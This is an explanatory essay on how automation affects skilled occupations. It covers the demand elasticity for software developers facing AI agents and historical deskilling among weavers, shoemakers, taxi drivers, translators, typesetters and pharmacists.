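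In a more recent test, Bessen examined computer use across American industries from 1984 to 2007. If demand for manufactured goods was closer to saturation than demand for services, computers should have eliminated more jobs in manufacturing. In the simplest comparison, average computer use was associated with job losses of about 3% a year in manufacturing and job growth about 1% a year faster in other industries. After Bessen allowed for lasting differences between industries, both estimates were negative, although manufacturing still did worse. The difference between the sectors is therefore fairly solid, but these results don't reliably show that computers created jobs outside manufacturing.

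Employment in cotton cloth production took more than a century to go from growing to shrinking. Software employment could make the same shift sooner if agents bring down the price of software faster. Bessen limits the argument to the next ten or twenty years partly because rapid cost cuts would themselves lower the elasticity of demand.

### Does anyone know the elasticity for software?

There is no trustworthy estimate of whether growing demand for software can keep pay up while more people enter, though Bessen (2026), in *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs*, comes closest. US software output, adjusted for price changes, has grown about 9.3% a year. Output per developer grew 3.9% a year from 2003 to 2022 and 6.0% a year from 2022 to 2025. Bessen concludes that for decades demand has been elastic enough to create jobs faster than productivity gains removed them, and sees no reason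 why a further 50% gain in productivity should be different.

Dividing 9.3 by 3.9 gives about 2.4, which would be the elasticity only if every extra sale came from lower prices. Over the same years, smartphones, cloud computing and online shopping gave people reasons to buy software whatever its price, which is growth in D. If D grew by a little over 7% a year and pay kept level with other prices, an elasticity of only 0.5 would produce the same 9.3%. The difference matters for forecasting because the next productivity gain would create more work for developers if ε is high, but not merely because D grew in the past.

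The price figures are doubtful too. Fleming (2024), in *Enterprise Information and Communications Technology Software Pricing and Developer Productivity Measurement*, notes that changes in business computing have raised questions about how far software prices have fallen. An error in the price index would distort both of Bessen's growth rates, since adjusted output and output per developer are both calculated from it.

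Other economists have tried to measure demand for the workers rather than for the software. To do that, they need to see how pay responds to a change in the number of workers that wasn't caused by demand for them. Immigration changes the number of workers, but Bound and colleagues point out that firms recruit computer scientists from abroad mainly when demand is already rising. They conclude that they can't reliably estimate the slope of demand, and instead assume elasticities from 1.3 to 4.0. They cite earlier estimates of 1.2 to 2.2 for engineers and about 3.0 for scientists with doctorates. These figures fall on both sides of the 1.6 in the example above. These elasticities also measure something slightly different, since an employer may respond to higher pay by replacing people with equipment as well as by producing less.

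Between 1994 and 2004, demand for computer scientists in the US grew fast enough to raise their pay even as more people entered the field. Employment grew by 41%, and pay rose by 3.2% relative to other technical and scientific jobs. In the simulation, pay in 2004 would have been another 2.8–3.8% higher if firms had been unable to recruit additional foreigners.

Early evidence on coding assistants gives less support to the argument that growing demand will sustain work for developers. In *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, Raymond and Dillon (2026) find that adopting GitHub Copilot cut firms' technical hiring by 29% after a year, with no change in technical headcount, so any extra software these firms made did not require enough labour to offset the fall in hiring.

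### The argument from unmet demand

Many programmers believe there is still much unmet demand for software. The programmer Kent Beck imagines a future in which "Every small business becomes a software company." When coal-burning engines became more efficient in the nineteenth century, Britain burned more coal because engines became worth using in more places, an effect known as Jevons's paradox. Willison (2024) applied this idea to code, arguing that if software gets much cheaper to write, many more organisations will want custom software, and hiring an engineer will be easier to justify because each one achieves more.

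The most concrete examples of unmet demand come from Laurie Voss's *We are all Product Engineers now*, which points to dentists and government departments with bad websites, and to small businesses, which run on "a spreadsheet and a group chat and a person who remembers stuff". Developers' high pay shows that demand is large compared with supply, but it doesn't show how many more customers would buy if the price fell. Voss therefore can't conclude from high pay that demand is practically infinite.

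The argument from unmet demand is mainly a claim that ε is high, and how high depends on what customers who are now priced out would pay. A dentist who would pay $15,000 for a booking system that costs $20,000 becomes a customer after a modest price cut. A village football club that would pay $50 for a fixtures page hardly matters to developers' pay, however many such clubs there are. Many public bodies have fixed budgets. A department that spends $1 million a year on software whatever the price will buy twice as much when the price halves. Its elasticity is 1, and at that elasticity higher productivity leaves pay unchanged and any entry lowers it.

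Cheaper development can also raise D if it leads to products that nobody could have sold before. But D could fall for a while if customers wait. Beck notes that people who expect programs to be cheaper next year have a reason not to commission one now, though they may start anyway because experiments are cheap.

GitLab, which sells tools to software teams, expects AI agents to increase demand for software engineering. Willison advises being very skeptical of this forecast because GitLab's business depends on the profession growing.

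Customers may, however, already have most of the software they want, which would mean a low ε. Fortune (2026) raises this possibility for office work generally, and it is also one explanation for the lost bookkeeping jobs. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer et al., 2026) provides some direct evidence for software. It studied more than 100,000 developers and found that AI tools up to and including autonomous agents raised the number of code changes by 180% but the number of finished releases by only 30%. In four app marketplaces, it found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use. This is evidence against large unmet demand, but it is not decisive, because new apps need time to find users, and a dentist's booking system or a school's timetable program would usually never appear in an app marketplace.

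The gap between code changes and releases also matters for A, which should measure software that customers can use. In the earlier example, the threshold for ε is about 2.5 when counting releases but would be about 1.4 when counting code changes.

The other reply is that people will want much more software, but developers may not be the ones to make it. In *Jevons Inversion*, davidsj objects that the usual argument "assumes the same people do the work". A dentist's receptionist might build the practice's booking system with an agent, without hiring a developer. In the formula, this lowers D, the demand for software made by developers. If the receptionist starts selling booking systems to other dentists, S rises instead.

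Agents may also do the work with hardly any human labour. The first equation would then no longer hold, because it assumes that more output requires more developers or more output from each. Suppose agents working alone supply half of all the software customers buy, at the same price as developers charge. This would affect developers in the same way as halving D, so even with ε at 2.5, their pay would fall by about 2% rather than rise by 20%. If agents could supply as much as anyone wanted for less than developers charge, further growth in demand wouldn't raise developers' pay, because customers would have no reason to pay a person more than the agent costs. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) says that Jevons's paradox depends on customers responding strongly to price and on technology not easily replacing the workers.

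*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates firms that can hire AI workers alongside people. Unemployment rose by 7.2 percentage points with a demand elasticity of 1.5, but by less than one point with elasticities of 4 and 8. AI did about a third of the work in every case, but when demand was more elastic, it mostly filled new positions and people kept theirs. Strong demand could therefore protect existing workers' jobs even if AI did much of the additional work. The reported results cover jobs and don't show what those workers would earn.

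Past automation offers some evidence of how much human labour each extra piece of software will need. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census, Bessen found only one, elevator operator, that had largely disappeared because of automation by 2010. But the machines of those decades could usually do only part of a job, and coding agents may come to do more. In a more relevant study, Demirer and colleagues estimate that AI and human effort are hard to substitute for each other in producing software, which is why a large increase in code led to so few extra releases. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* argues that people decide what to build and deliver it, while AI speeds up the work in between. As long as that holds, more software still means more work for people, though, as with the nurse's rota system, not necessarily for developers.

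## Did factory machines turn skilled crafts into unskilled labour?

In the decades around 1800, British cotton weavers worked at home on hand-driven looms. Demand for their cloth grew fast, but almost anyone could join the trade, and their pay collapsed. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, use the weavers' history to ask when workers share in the gains from new machinery.

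### The hand-loom weavers

Machines changed spinning first. Turning 100 pounds of raw cotton into yarn took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s and about 300 hours by 1795. All this cheap yarn had to be woven, and at first no machine could weave it well, so weavers' earnings rose to as much as 40 shillings a week, reportedly for four days' work. Thousands of people took up weaving, including spinners who had lost their work to the machines.

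Acemoglu and Johnson call the weavers skilled artisans in one passage but say in another that weaving generally needed no great skill. Cotton weaving was easy to learn, cost little to start, and could employ a whole family at home. The weavers' high pay in the 1790s was therefore probably due more to a shortage of weavers than to the rarity of their skill, and such a shortage lasts only until enough newcomers have learned the work.

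| Year | Hand-loom weavers | Cotton factory workers (spinning and weaving) | Weavers' weekly earnings, in old pence (240 to the pound) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1788 | 108,000 | 60,000 | – |
| 1806 | 184,000 | 90,000 | 240 |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 126,000 | 99 |
| 1831 | 240,000 | 187,000 | 75 (in 1830) |
| 1850 | 40,000 | 331,000 | – |
| 1862 | 3,000 | 452,000 | – |

Weavers' weekly earnings fell by 59% between 1806 and 1820, and their purchasing power also fell by more than half. Power looms, which ran in factories on water or steam, can't explain why this fall began. Britain had only 2,400 of them in 1813, against 212,000 hand-loom weavers, and the early ones were hardly faster than a hand loom. By then, the pay for weaving a piece of muslin at Bolton, near Manchester, had been falling since about 1800.

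Easy entry explains the early fall better, although the wars with France also disrupted trade in these years. Weavers seem to have responded to lower rates by working longer, up to 16 hours a day, six days a week by the 1830s, and the extra cloth probably pushed rates down further. Power looms accounted for more of the fall from the 1820s. By the mid-1820s, one boy minding two power looms could make up to fifteen times as much cloth as a weaver at home.

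In 1820, factory workers already earned about a quarter more than hand-loom weavers, yet the number of weavers stayed at about 240,000 for another decade. Some weavers didn't want to give up their independence, but there were also too few factory jobs for them, and the mills preferred to hire women and children. These totals don't track individuals, so some weavers may have left while others took their place. Still, most of the jobs in the trade remained for a long time after pay had collapsed.

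Robert Allen, an economic historian, argued in a 2018 paper on the hand loom and the power loom that a period of high earnings for hand-loom weavers helped to end their trade. High earnings made the labour that a power loom could save more valuable, so even fairly inefficient looms became worth developing and using. If Allen is right, the automation of spinning made weavers better off at first, then gave inventors a stronger reason to automate weaving.

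In 1819 the economist David Ricardo told the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour, but by 1821 he had added a chapter to his main book withdrawing this view. Acemoglu and Johnson suggest that Ricardo had at first generalised from the spinners, many of whom could move into weaving. When weaving was automated too, no other trade was growing fast enough to take in the weavers. Acemoglu and Johnson also blame the weavers' lack of power, since fewer than a tenth of British men could vote and the law kept workers from bargaining collectively.

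The weavers lost more than pay. The historian E. P. Thompson emphasised that a weaver at home decided when to work and could talk or sing with the family while working. A weaver who took a factory job to protect the family's income gave up most of that.

### The same shoe made by hand and by machine

Shoemaking needed more training than cotton weaving, so it is a better test of whether factories replaced skilled workers with unskilled ones. The Hand and Machine Labor study, an unusually detailed investigation that the US Congress ordered in 1894, covered shoemaking among other trades. Government agents visited modern factories and listed every operation in making a particular product. They then looked for a workshop that still made the same product by hand, or for people who remembered how. The report, published in 1899, contains 672 pairs of hand and machine methods, but it was so complicated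 that economists hardly used it for a century.

Atack, Margo and Rhode (2019), in *"Automation" of Manufacturing in the Late Nineteenth Century*, turned the study into a database. One pair compares hand and factory production of 100 pairs of men's laced shoes. A shoemaker working by hand carried out 72 tasks, including carving a wooden model of each customer's feet. The factory bought standard models from a supplier and divided the work into 173 tasks, 80 of which used steam power. Across all manufactured products, factories needed on average about a seventh of the labour time that hand production did.

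About a third of the factories' tasks had no counterpart in the workshops. People had to look after the steam engine, supervise other workers, and inspect goods that no single worker was responsible for any more. Only about 4% of the hand tasks disappeared. Most survived in some form, but different people did them.

The later paper *De-skilling* (Atack, Margo and Rhode, 2024) measures how much less skilled the factory workers were. It classifies workers by job title in 4,398 operations that were done in both hand workshops and factories. Skilled workers, mostly craftsmen whose occupations required long training, did 44% of the work in the workshops and 13% in the factories when every operation counts equally. Weighted by the time each operation took, the fall is smaller, from about 37% to 16%. In 30% of the operations, less skilled workers had completely replaced skilled ones.

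Powered machinery can't explain all of the deskilling, because skilled workers' share also fell from 43% to 18% in operations for which the factories used none. Owners chose which operations to mechanise, perhaps for reasons connected with the workers' skill, so Atack and colleagues used the wording of the hand tasks to estimate the machinery's effect. An expert on the history of technology, without seeing what the factories had done, sorted verbs such as "cutting" and "overseeing" by whether nineteenth-century engineers could have mechanised the activity. Comparing operations on this basis, Atack and colleagues found that powered machinery made deskilling about 10 percentage points more likely, which accounts for only 16% of the deskilling.

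The division of labour seems to have mattered much more than machinery. On average, a worker in a hand workshop did almost half of the operations in making a product, while a factory worker did 9%. This difference accounts for about 45% of the deskilling in the later paper's statistical model, which also controls for powered machinery. Unlike the estimate for machinery, this one is only a correlation, but the explanation is plausible because someone who cuts out the same piece of leather all day doesn't need to know how to make a shoe.

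The study probably overstates how much skill manufacturing as a whole lost, because the agents deliberately compared the most modern factories with the most old-fashioned workshops. The 44% and 13% figures also leave out the new tasks, which had no hand version for comparison. The factory's skilled share therefore excludes the engineer who kept the steam engine running and the clerks in the office.

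### Farm workers who became skilled weavers

Another weakness of classifying workers by job title is that a machine operator counts as less skilled than a craftsman, however much the operator has learned on the job. James Bessen examined this problem using records of individual weavers at the textile mills of Lowell, Massachusetts. From the 1820s, these mills recruited young women without craft training from New England farms and taught them to run power looms.

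Bessen's *Was Mechanization De-Skilling?* (2011) found that the women weavers learned a great deal at work. A loom could weave by itself, but a weaver had to notice when a thread broke, repair it and restart the loom. As inventors automated more of the weaver's tasks, mills gave each weaver more looms, and her skill at the remaining tasks became more valuable.

Suppose a loom runs for ten minutes before a thread breaks, and a beginner needs two minutes to repair it while an experienced weaver needs one. If each weaver minds a single loom, the experienced one produces only 9% more cloth. If each minds as many looms as she can keep busy, the beginner can keep about five running and the experienced weaver about ten. The experienced weaver then produces about twice as much cloth, so experience makes a bigger difference to output even though the machines do more of the work.

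The mills began to pay for this skill only after decades. Bessen later argued that experience in one mill was at first worth little to other employers, and that pay rose once there was a proper market for experienced weavers. In Britain too, according to Acemoglu and Johnson, real wages in the cotton factories hardly rose between about 1820 and 1850.

Lowell is good evidence that work can look unskilled at first and later come to need expertise. It doesn't show that displaced craft workers recovered, because most of those who gained the new skills were young women from farms who had never been hand-loom weavers. An occupation changed by software could lose its old expertise, let in untrained people and become well paid again a generation later, with hardly any of its original workers still in it.

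### Braverman on why employers divide up crafts

The mathematician Charles Babbage observed in 1832 that an employer who hires one craftsman for a whole job has to pay the craftsman's rate even for the easy parts. By splitting the job up, the employer can pay for only as much skill as each part needs. Harry Braverman built on this observation when he set out the theory of deskilling in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974).

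Suppose a cabinet takes ten hours to make. Two of those hours need a cabinetmaker, who earns $30 an hour, but a labourer earning $10 an hour could do the rest. If the cabinetmaker does everything, the labour costs $300. If the labourer does the easy parts, it costs $140, without any new machine. But each cabinet now uses two hours of the cabinetmaker's time instead of ten, so sales would have to grow fivefold to keep all existing cabinetmakers in skilled work.

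Autor and Thompson's model leaves out this kind of splitting, but Braverman thought it was a main purpose of modern management. In the early twentieth century, the engineer Frederick Taylor taught managers to study how workers did their jobs, plan the work in an office, and hand it back as detailed instructions. Braverman called this the separation of conception from execution. It made labour cheaper and gave managers control, because workers who no longer understood the whole process were easier to replace and had less say over its pace. Braverman expected the same for clerks and other office workers, and later writers applied the theory to programmers.

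The Hand and Machine Labor study gives some support to this theory, since the division of labour explains more of the deskilling there than powered machinery does. But Atack and colleagues prefer to explain the division of labour by the size of the market. The factories' production runs were typically about 15 times as large as the workshops', and canals and railways had given them bigger markets. A shoemaker with one customer at a time couldn't have kept a separate worker busy on each of 173 tasks. The two explanations are compatible, since a large market makes it possible to divide the work and cheaper labour makes it profitable. The study didn't investigate why the work was divided, so it can't show how much managers also cared about control.

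The difference between machinery and the division of labour matters for software because coding agents could reduce the division of labour. Factory machines helped employers replace one shoemaker with many narrow specialists, whereas an agent may let one developer do work that used to take a designer, a tester and a database specialist. Atack and colleagues think AI and robotics may differ from nineteenth-century machinery in this way, and that workers may now be safer with several different skills than with one narrow one. Less division of labour wouldn't protect developers' skills from the agent itself, but it would remove what seems to have been the main cause of deskilling in the factories.

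### A deskilled craft in a more skilled workforce

Sociologists soon tested whether work in general had become less skilled, as Braverman's theory suggested. Kenneth Spenner compared editions of the US government's *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, which describes what each job involves, and in 1979 reported little overall change in skill between the mid-1960s and the mid-1970s, perhaps a slight rise. Paul Attewell's *The Deskilling Controversy* (1987) criticised the theory for relying on case studies of declining crafts, which can miss skilled jobs appearing elsewhere.

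In a 1983 review, Spenner separated two ways in which the average skill of a workforce can change. The content of a job can change, and so can the number of people who do it. If job i employs a share s of all workers and needs k years of training, the change in average training is

Δ average = Σ (old sᵢ × Δkᵢ) + Σ (Δsᵢ × new kᵢ)

The first sum is the effect of changes within jobs. The second is the effect of people moving between jobs, or of young people choosing different jobs from their parents.

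The average training of a workforce can rise even as a craft loses skill. In an invented town of 100 workers, 20 are shoemakers with four years' training, 70 are labourers with none, and 10 are clerks with six, so the average is 1.4 years. A factory then cuts the training needed to make shoes to one year, and over time the number of clerks grows to 40 while the number of labourers falls to 40. Deskilling in shoemaking lowers the average by 0.6 years, but the growth in clerks raises it by 1.8, so it ends up at 2.6. If the new clerks are the labourers' children, the shoemakers have gained nothing from this rise.

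Erik Olin Wright and Joachim Singelmann found that, within American industries in the 1960s, a growing share of workers had little control over their work. Employment was also moving towards industries where more workers had such control, which largely hid the change in the overall figures. A later study that Wright co-wrote found that the trend within industries had reversed by the 1970s, which is harder to reconcile with Braverman's theory.

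In *Technical Change and the Relative Demand for Skilled Labor*, Katz and Margo (2014) use census records to estimate how many people did each kind of work as factories replaced workshops. They show the same contrast between manufacturing and the American economy as a whole.

| Share of workers | Manufacturing, 1850 | Manufacturing, 1910 | Whole economy, 1850 | Whole economy, 1910 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
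| White-collar | 3% | 12% | 7% | 20% |
| Skilled manual (artisans) | 39% | 23% | 12% | 12% |
| Machine operatives, labourers and service workers outside farming | 58% | 65% | 29% | 38% |
| Farmers and farm supervisors | – | – | 24% | 17% |
| Farm labourers | – | – | 29% | 14% |

In manufacturing, the share of artisans fell while the shares of less skilled workers and of managers and clerks rose. Katz and Margo call this shrinking of the middle "hollowing out". Across the whole economy, artisans kept their 12% share, partly because manufacturing was growing and growing cities needed builders. The white-collar share nearly tripled.

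Katz and Margo conclude that the economy as a whole was not deskilled, since low-skill jobs fell from 57.5% to 51.8% of the total. But this fall depends on classifying farm labourers as low-skilled, because their decline accounts for all of it. Outside farming, the share of workers in low-skill jobs rose by about nine percentage points. Braverman had complained about this kind of classification. Census officials ranked factory operatives as semi-skilled and farm labourers as unskilled, so a farm worker who could handle animals, crops and tools appeared to gain skill by moving to a factory and repeating one operation. The growth of white-collar work doesn't depend on this ranking, so it is stronger evidence against general deskilling than the fall in low-skill jobs.

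Average skill can also fall when old occupations decline. De Pleijt and Weisdorf (2017), in *Human capital formation from occupations*, classified the occupations of more than 30,000 English men who lived between 1550 and 1850. The share of unskilled workers grew from 20% in the late sixteenth century to nearly 40% in the early nineteenth, mainly as the share of semi-skilled manual workers shrank, while the share of highly skilled workmen rose only modestly. Factories replacing workshops was one cause of the deskilling, which also happened in farming, where land had become concentrated in fewer hands. Average skill held up better in America, partly because offices, shops and schools were creating so many new jobs.

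In America, artisans on the whole also kept their pay advantage. Katz and Margo estimate that skilled artisans earned 1.94 times as much as common labourers in the 1820s, 1.75 times in the 1840s and 1.95 times in the 1870s. Over the same half-century, clerks' pay rose from 1.89 to 2.24 times that of labourers. The wage records come from army forts, which employed masons and other tradesmen whose work factories had not taken over. They show that the decline of crafts taken over by factories didn't lower skilled manual pay in general, but not what happened to the pay of shoemakers who had to compete with shoe factories.

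## What happened to taxi drivers, translators, typesetters and pharmacists?

Factories changed the machines, the workplace and the division of labour at the same time, so it is hard to separate their effects on a shoemaker's pay. Satellite navigation seems a simpler case because it took over one task, finding the way, which for some taxi drivers had taken the longest to learn.

### Taxi drivers

Since 1865, London's black-cab drivers have had to pass an examination called the Knowledge. Candidates learn 320 routes and about 25,000 streets within six miles of Charing Cross, along with the hotels, hospitals and theatres on them. An examiner then names two places, and the candidate recites the best route between them street by street. Most people need three or four years to pass.

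By the late 2000s, a cheap satnav could give anybody a usable route. Thompson told MIT Sloan that this automated the expertise of taxi drivers and brought "lower wages, but many more drivers". In London, satnavs alone don't seem to have reduced the number of black-cab drivers. The city had about 25,000 licensed black-cab drivers in the mid-2000s and about the same number in 2014, when most people carried a map on their phone. The number fell only after that, to roughly 17,000 by 2025. Meanwhile, the number of licensed minicab drivers, who don't take the Knowledge, rose from about 65,000 to more than 100,000.

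The timing points to Uber, which reached London in 2012 and lets passengers order a car through an app. Only black cabs may pick up people who hail them in the street, while passengers have to book minicabs in advance. Booking used to mean phoning an office and waiting. Once the app made it almost as quick as hailing a cab, the black cabs' exclusive right was worth much less. Newcomers could find their way by satnav and get passengers through the app. Drivers still need the Knowledge to drive a black cab, but they no longer need it for most of the business of driving Londoners around.

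The best-known estimate of Uber's effect on taxi drivers comes from the United States. *Drivers of disruption?* (Berger, Chen and Frey, 2018) compares cities that Uber reached in different years. If drivers' earnings fall in cities where Uber has just arrived, but not in cities still without it, Uber is the likely cause. The paper also compares taxi drivers with bus and truck drivers in the same city, whom Uber didn't affect. The published study estimates that taxi drivers' earnings fell by about 10% and finds no significant change in how much they worked.

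Berger, Chen and Frey's 2017 working paper of the same title gives more detail, using census survey data from 2009 to 2015 on the 50 largest metropolitan areas. The survey counts Uber drivers as taxi drivers, so most of them appear as self-employed taxi drivers.

| Change after Uber's arrival | Simple comparison | Allowing for each city's own trend |
|---|---|---|
| Hours worked, employed drivers | +4% | +7% |
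| Hours worked, self-employed drivers | +42% | +47% |
| Hourly earnings, employed drivers | −10% | −8% |
| Hourly earnings, self-employed drivers | +10% | +8% |

The study's most quoted result is a 47% rise in self-employed driving, but the margin of error runs from a fall of about a fifth to nearly a tripling. The estimate may also be too low, since 61% of Uber drivers had another job and many would have given that as their occupation. Of the eight figures in the table, only the 10% fall in employed drivers' earnings is clearly different from zero. Even that may not mean that individual drivers' pay fell, because the survey uses a new sample of people every year. If the best-paid employees were the first to switch to Uber, average earnings among those who stayed would fall even if nobody's pay changed.

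The study reveals very little about the effect of satnavs. Drivers in every city could buy one whether or not Uber had arrived, so comparing cities cancels out most of what satnavs did by themselves. The study measures everything else that Uber brought. Its drivers didn't need a taxi permit, which in New York had sold for over a million dollars. They could work when they liked, and the app matched them with passengers so well that they spent less time driving empty. In San Francisco, the average number of rides per taxi fell by 65% between 2012 and 2014. A driver who knows every street still earns less per hour if the car is empty for longer. Satnavs were probably necessary for so many amateurs to take up driving, but nobody has measured how many would have done so with a paper map.

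A Japanese experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of a tool. In *AI, Skill, and Productivity*, since published in *Management Science*, Kanazawa, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2022) studied taxi drivers in Yokohama. Japan didn't permit services like Uber at the time. About 500 drivers, roughly 6% of the city's total, got free use of an app called AI Navi for most of December 2019. The app predicts where passengers are likely to be and suggests a route past them. Knowing where to find passengers is valuable expertise for these drivers, who spend 58% of their working time looking for the next customer.

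Drivers tended to switch the app on when business was slow, so searches with it lasted longer on average than searches without it (15.6 minutes against 11.7). Kanazawa and colleagues therefore compared each driver's searches with and without the app, adjusting for district, date and hour, and found that the app cut search time by 5%. The reduction was about 7% for the least skilled third of drivers, judged by their performance in the two months before the trial, and essentially zero for the most skilled third. The gap between the two groups narrowed by 14%.

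Drivers spend 58% of the working day searching for customers, so a 7% cut in search time allows roughly 4% more trips an hour. They earned a share of their fares, and the app didn't shift them towards shorter trips, so the weaker drivers' hourly pay probably rose by about as much, although the study had no data on pay. The best drivers would lose only if the others took their passengers or if newcomers joined the trade, and a month's trial with so few drivers was unlikely to cause either. In the University of Tokyo's *AI narrows the productivity gap* (2025), Yasutora Watanabe, one of the researchers, calls the app a "deskilling" technology. The term is fair in that finding customers now takes less ability, but only existing taxi drivers had the app, and 61% of them never switched it on.

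### Translators

Translators have lost a much larger part of their work than taxi drivers have. Many translation agencies no longer pay anyone to translate a text from scratch. They run it through a machine and pay a freelancer to correct the result, a task known as post-editing. The Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* quotes a Czech subtitler whose agency cut its rate from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video when it switched to post-editing.

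A lower rate doesn't have to mean lower pay, since correcting may be quicker than translating. The subtitler would need to work about 3.3 times as fast to earn the same per hour. *Lost in compensation* (Girletti and Lefer, 2025), a survey of freelancers, found that Belgian agencies paid an average of 10 euro cents a word for translation and 6 cents for post-editing. At those rates, someone who translates 400 words an hour earns €40 and would have to post-edit 667 words an hour to match it. Some translators say they can't speed up that much without letting errors through. One told the Financial Times that checking a machine translation properly means examining both texts at once and is "two or three times harder than pure translation work".

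Swiss freelancers have done better with the same technology. In Girletti and Lefer's survey, 60% of them were satisfied with their income, compared with 38% of the Belgians. Most Swiss post-editors work directly for clients and often charge by the hour, at nearly €100 on average, while most Belgian ones work for agencies at a rate per word. When a post-editor charges by the hour, the client pays for the extra time it takes to fix a bad machine translation. However, the Swiss respondents also had more experience, which may explain some of the difference, and neither survey could reach people who had already quit.

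US figures combine translators with interpreters, who work with speech or sign language. The figures for 2016 and 2023 come from Slator, a news site for the language industry, and those for 2025 from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Interpreters and Translators*.

| | 2016 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 68,200 | 78,300 | 73,900 |
| Median annual pay | $46,120 | – | $60,170 |
| Median for all workers | $37,040 | – | $50,980 |
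| Translators' advantage | 25% | – | 18% |

In 2016 the government expected 80,300 jobs for translators by 2026. Employment nearly reached that level and then began to fall. Translators' median pay fell by 2–3% after inflation between 2016 and 2025, while the median for all workers rose by about as much. The Financial Times gives a bleaker account, reporting that translators' typical pay is now below the average for the whole economy. Both can be right, because very high earners raise that average well above the median. The pay figures also exclude the self-employed, who hold 28% of the jobs and have probably fared worst.

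To find out how much of this was due to machine translation, Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 US local labour markets after Google Translate became a phone app in 2010. Translator employment did worse where people used Google Translate more. In a summary of the study, Frey puts the shortfall at about 28,000 jobs by 2023. These are mostly jobs that were never created, since translator employment was still growing overall, but the number is large for so small an occupation. Employers also became less likely to ask for foreign languages in other jobs.

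Frey adds that the American translation industry grew from $33.5 billion to $37 billion between 2012 and 2021. Consumer prices rose by about 18% over those years, so unless the figures are already adjusted for inflation, the industry's real revenue shrank slightly. People read far more translated text than before, but most of the extra translation came free from a machine, and customers often took over the translator's work themselves.

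It is less clear whether less trained people have also entered the profession. Experienced translators told the Financial Times that they refuse post-editing work and that less skilled people are taking it. 虎嗅网's *AI翻译冲击下，翻译行业从业者面临生存困境与转型抉择* (2026), a Chinese article based on interviews with four translators, describes newcomers who can't get in. Rates for written work had fallen from 350–500 yuan per thousand characters to 150–200 or less, and clients wanted people with years of experience. The cheap jobs that beginners used to learn on had mostly gone to machines or paid next to nothing. Both accounts can be true if beginners can still get the worst-paid post-editing work but can't use it to move up.

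China's national figures look a little like people entering an occupation while its returns fall. *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？* (樊, 2026) reports from an industry survey that the number of people working in translation was still growing by 0.9% a year, to about 6.9 million, although the industry's output fell in 2025. Machines alone did nearly 30% of companies' translation tasks, and people edited machine output for about another 40%. The output figure excludes technology firms that sell AI translation, so it understates how much translation customers bought.

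If machines had only made translation easier to enter, Autor and Thompson's theory would predict lower pay and more jobs. In the United States, translators' relative pay has fallen and, recently, so has the number of jobs, which suggests that demand for human translators has fallen too. Data from online freelance markets also suggest a fall in demand. According to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), freelance translators completed fewer tasks and earned less after the release of ChatGPT, but the price of a task hardly changed.

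Some translators have escaped by specialising. One of the four in the Chinese article runs a firm that interpreted mainly at medical and car-industry conferences and lost half its income in 2020. The firm has since specialised in medical translation and recovered most of the loss. *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* (2025) describes a market splitting into good work at the top and threatened work at the bottom. Experience alone doesn't seem to be enough to reach the top, at least in film and television, where *Working Conditions of Audiovisual Translators in Europe* (2026) finds only a limited link between experience and income.

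The Financial Times argues that developers have fared better than translators because AI took the routine part of developers' work, typing out code, but the creative part of translation. This is plausible for the coding assistants of a few years ago, but less convincing for agents that also find bugs and choose designs. The translators' history is also a reason not to rely too much on early results. Eighteen years after Google Translate appeared, Michigan Public (2024) still reported that the "great AI massacre of translator jobs has not arrived", but the number of jobs was already close to its peak.

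### Typesetters and graphic designers

Until the 1970s, setting a newspaper page was a skilled manual trade. Compositors served apprenticeships of several years, learned to read type upside down and backwards, and worked with lines of machine-cast metal type. Photographic typesetting then replaced it. From 1985, desktop publishing let one person write, set and lay out a page at a desk, using an Apple Macintosh, a laser printer and the layout program PageMaker.

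The 1970 US census counted well over 100,000 compositors and typesetters. By the 2020s, official statistics counted only a few thousand desktop publishers, who do much of the remaining typesetting work, and roughly a quarter of a million graphic designers. Bessen uses typesetters and designers to illustrate how computers can move work from one group of people to another. A designer who once marked up a layout and sent it to a typesetter could now do both jobs. Bessen found that American occupations that used computers had tended to grow faster since 1980, partly at the expense of other occupations in the same industry.

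Designers got more work, but not all of them got much more pay. Their median pay in the mid-2020s was a little over $60,000, above the national median but far below a developer's. Bessen points out that the typical designer's pay barely grew for decades, while pay grew faster for the best-paid designers, often those who kept up with web and mobile work. Cheap software let many more people call themselves designers, but it also led to websites and apps for them to design.

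These totals don't show whether typesetters became designers, but the history of newspaper printers suggests that few did. In 1974, the New York printers' union allowed the city's newspapers to automate in return for lifetime jobs for about 1,800 members. At the *New York Times*, men who had operated casting machines learned to cut out strips of photographic type and paste them onto boards. They kept their wages, but the new work required far less training, and computers soon took it over too. The newspapers didn't need to replace printers who retired. In 1986, Rupert Murdoch's London newspapers moved to a plant where journalists typed their articles straight into the system, and dismissed about 5,500 striking print workers.

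Typesetters knew how to space letters and break lines, and layout programs came to do most of that automatically. Design required visual judgement and dealing with clients, which typesetters' apprenticeships had not taught. Combined job counts for typesetting and design would have shown skilled work growing, even though most typesetters lost their trade. This is close to Voss's picture of programming as an ability that people in other jobs pick up, and it shows that people with no other marketable skill can lose their occupation when this happens.

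### Pharmacists

Pharmacists also lost the task that had defined their craft. In the 1920s, American pharmacists mixed, or compounded, most prescriptions themselves. Drug companies then began to sell finished pills, and by 1970 pharmacists were compounding only about one prescription in a hundred. Computers later took over the record-keeping and much of the checking for dangerous drug combinations.

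Pharmacists' pay still rose. In *A Most Egalitarian Profession*, Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz (2016) traced how pharmacy became a highly paid occupation with an unusually small pay gap between men and women. They attribute the small gap partly to standard pills and shared computer records, which made pharmacists interchangeable. Customers no longer needed the particular pharmacist who had mixed last month's medicine, so employing someone part-time cost little extra.

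Only other pharmacists could replace a pharmacist, because every US state requires a licence, so they avoided the weak position that easily replaced workers usually have. Drugstore chains could, as Babbage advised, give the easy parts of the job to less trained technicians, who count pills and fill bottles for roughly a third of a pharmacist's pay. The chains could not hand over the rest, because the law reserved the final check for pharmacists.

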